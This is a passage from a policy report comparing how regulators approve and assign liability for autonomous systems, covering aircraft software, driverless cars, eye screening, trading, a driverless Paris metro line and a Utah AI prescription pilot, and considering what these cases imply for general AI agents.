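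The standard fits learned components badly, because engineers can't trace a single weight in a neural network to a requirement. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help certify a small network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They could check, for example, that the estimate falls as signs of wear increase. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Although regulators have decades of experience with automatic flight, the proposed rules cover only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave more independent AI for later.

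On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a limit of roughly $200,000, so compensation up to that amount doesn't have to wait until someone establishes what went wrong. Above the limit, the airline is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. Countries must make their airlines carry insurance, and an airline can try to recover its payments from the manufacturer. These rules were in place when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software on each plane repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor.

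### Liability recurs more often than proof

| Case | Evidence demanded | Who pays for harm | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, California | Company's own tests, staged permits, crash reports | Whoever is liable under ordinary law; the company must show it can pay $5 million | None required |
| Driverless cars, Britain | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | Insurer first, then whoever was at fault | None required |
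| Eye screening | Clinical trial with targets fixed in advance | Developer, by its own promise | None |
| Prescription renewal, Utah | Doctors' review of early cases, then samples | Not yet settled by courts; the company has a policy | None |
| Automated trading, United States | Working limits, reviewed and certified each year | The firm that trades | None required |
| Aircraft software | Traced requirements, tests and independent review | Airline first, then possibly the manufacturer | Accepted in place of some tests |

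No regulator in these cases made formal proof a condition of acting without human approval, but in every case a victim has somebody to claim against. Liability is also a much older condition than proof. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the Code of Hammurabi, which nearly 4,000 years ago prescribed death for a builder if his badly built house fell and killed its owner, long before anyone could calculate whether a wall would stand.

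Even where victims have somebody to sue, the liability rule may be unclear. Only the British car law and the Montreal Convention get money to victims before anyone decides who was at fault. Traders rely on ordinary contract law, the eye-screening company accepted liability voluntarily, and victims in California and Utah have to use laws that predate the machines. In general, regulators insisted on an identifiable company with some ability to pay, and often left the exact rule for later.

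Six cases can't establish what is usual everywhere, and railways are an exception in their use of formal proof. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998, and its engineers proved that the safety-critical software, over 80,000 lines of code, met its specification. The European standard for railway software "highly recommends" formal methods at the two highest safety levels. A metro is unusually well suited to formal proof. Its trains can only go forwards or backwards on a closed track, the operator knows where all of them are, and a stopped train is nearly always safe. By contrast, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car shares the road with other drivers and pedestrians. Proof seems to become normal where engineers can describe the surroundings almost completely, regardless of how serious an accident would be.

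Elsewhere, regulators reduced what they needed to know. The FDA only had to assess how often IDx-DR chose correctly between two answers. Waymo released its cars in stages, starting in a few cities. Regulators could then use crash reports, monthly reviews and pilots' incident reports to decide whether to withdraw permission, as California did with Cruise. Monitoring works better for cars than for eye tests because crashes are easy to notice, while a missed eye disease may stay hidden for years. This is one reason the FDA wanted a trial beforehand and California was more willing to learn from cars already in use.

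### From narrow machines to general agents

Interface uses the British car law as a model for AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and would move liability from the user towards the developer as the level rises, with insurers paying victims promptly in the meantime. It acknowledges that vehicles have a narrower task than agents, and this difference makes the levels harder to apply. A car is either driving itself or not, and its computer records which, but an agent may ask for approval before one step and act alone on the next, so its general level doesn't show who controlled the step that did the harm.

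The evidence transfers less easily to AI agents than the liability rule does. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police have counted crashes per mile for decades, and the eye-screening trial had specialists to supply the right answers. No one keeps a comparable count of how often human assistants send a damaging email or cancel the wrong booking. Without it, a company can measure its agent's errors but can't easily show that they are rarer than a person's. The driverless-car record also covers only one company's cars on certain streets, while a language model that both writes code and negotiates leases doesn't work within similar limits.

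A company can still give a general model a narrow job. An agent that can only reorder office supplies from five approved sellers, under a daily cap, is fairly similar to a trading program with pre-trade limits. The experience of traders and car makers is a reasonable guide to that agent, but not to the same model with unrestricted web access and the company's passwords.

Utah is the best available test because Doctronic put a conversational AI into a narrow job of this kind there. In July 2026, six months after launch, human doctors were still reviewing every refill, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected full automation soon. In August the pilot was still in its first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that there were four pilots by October. One lets an AI issue first-time prescriptions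 for acne, but a doctor must also review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).
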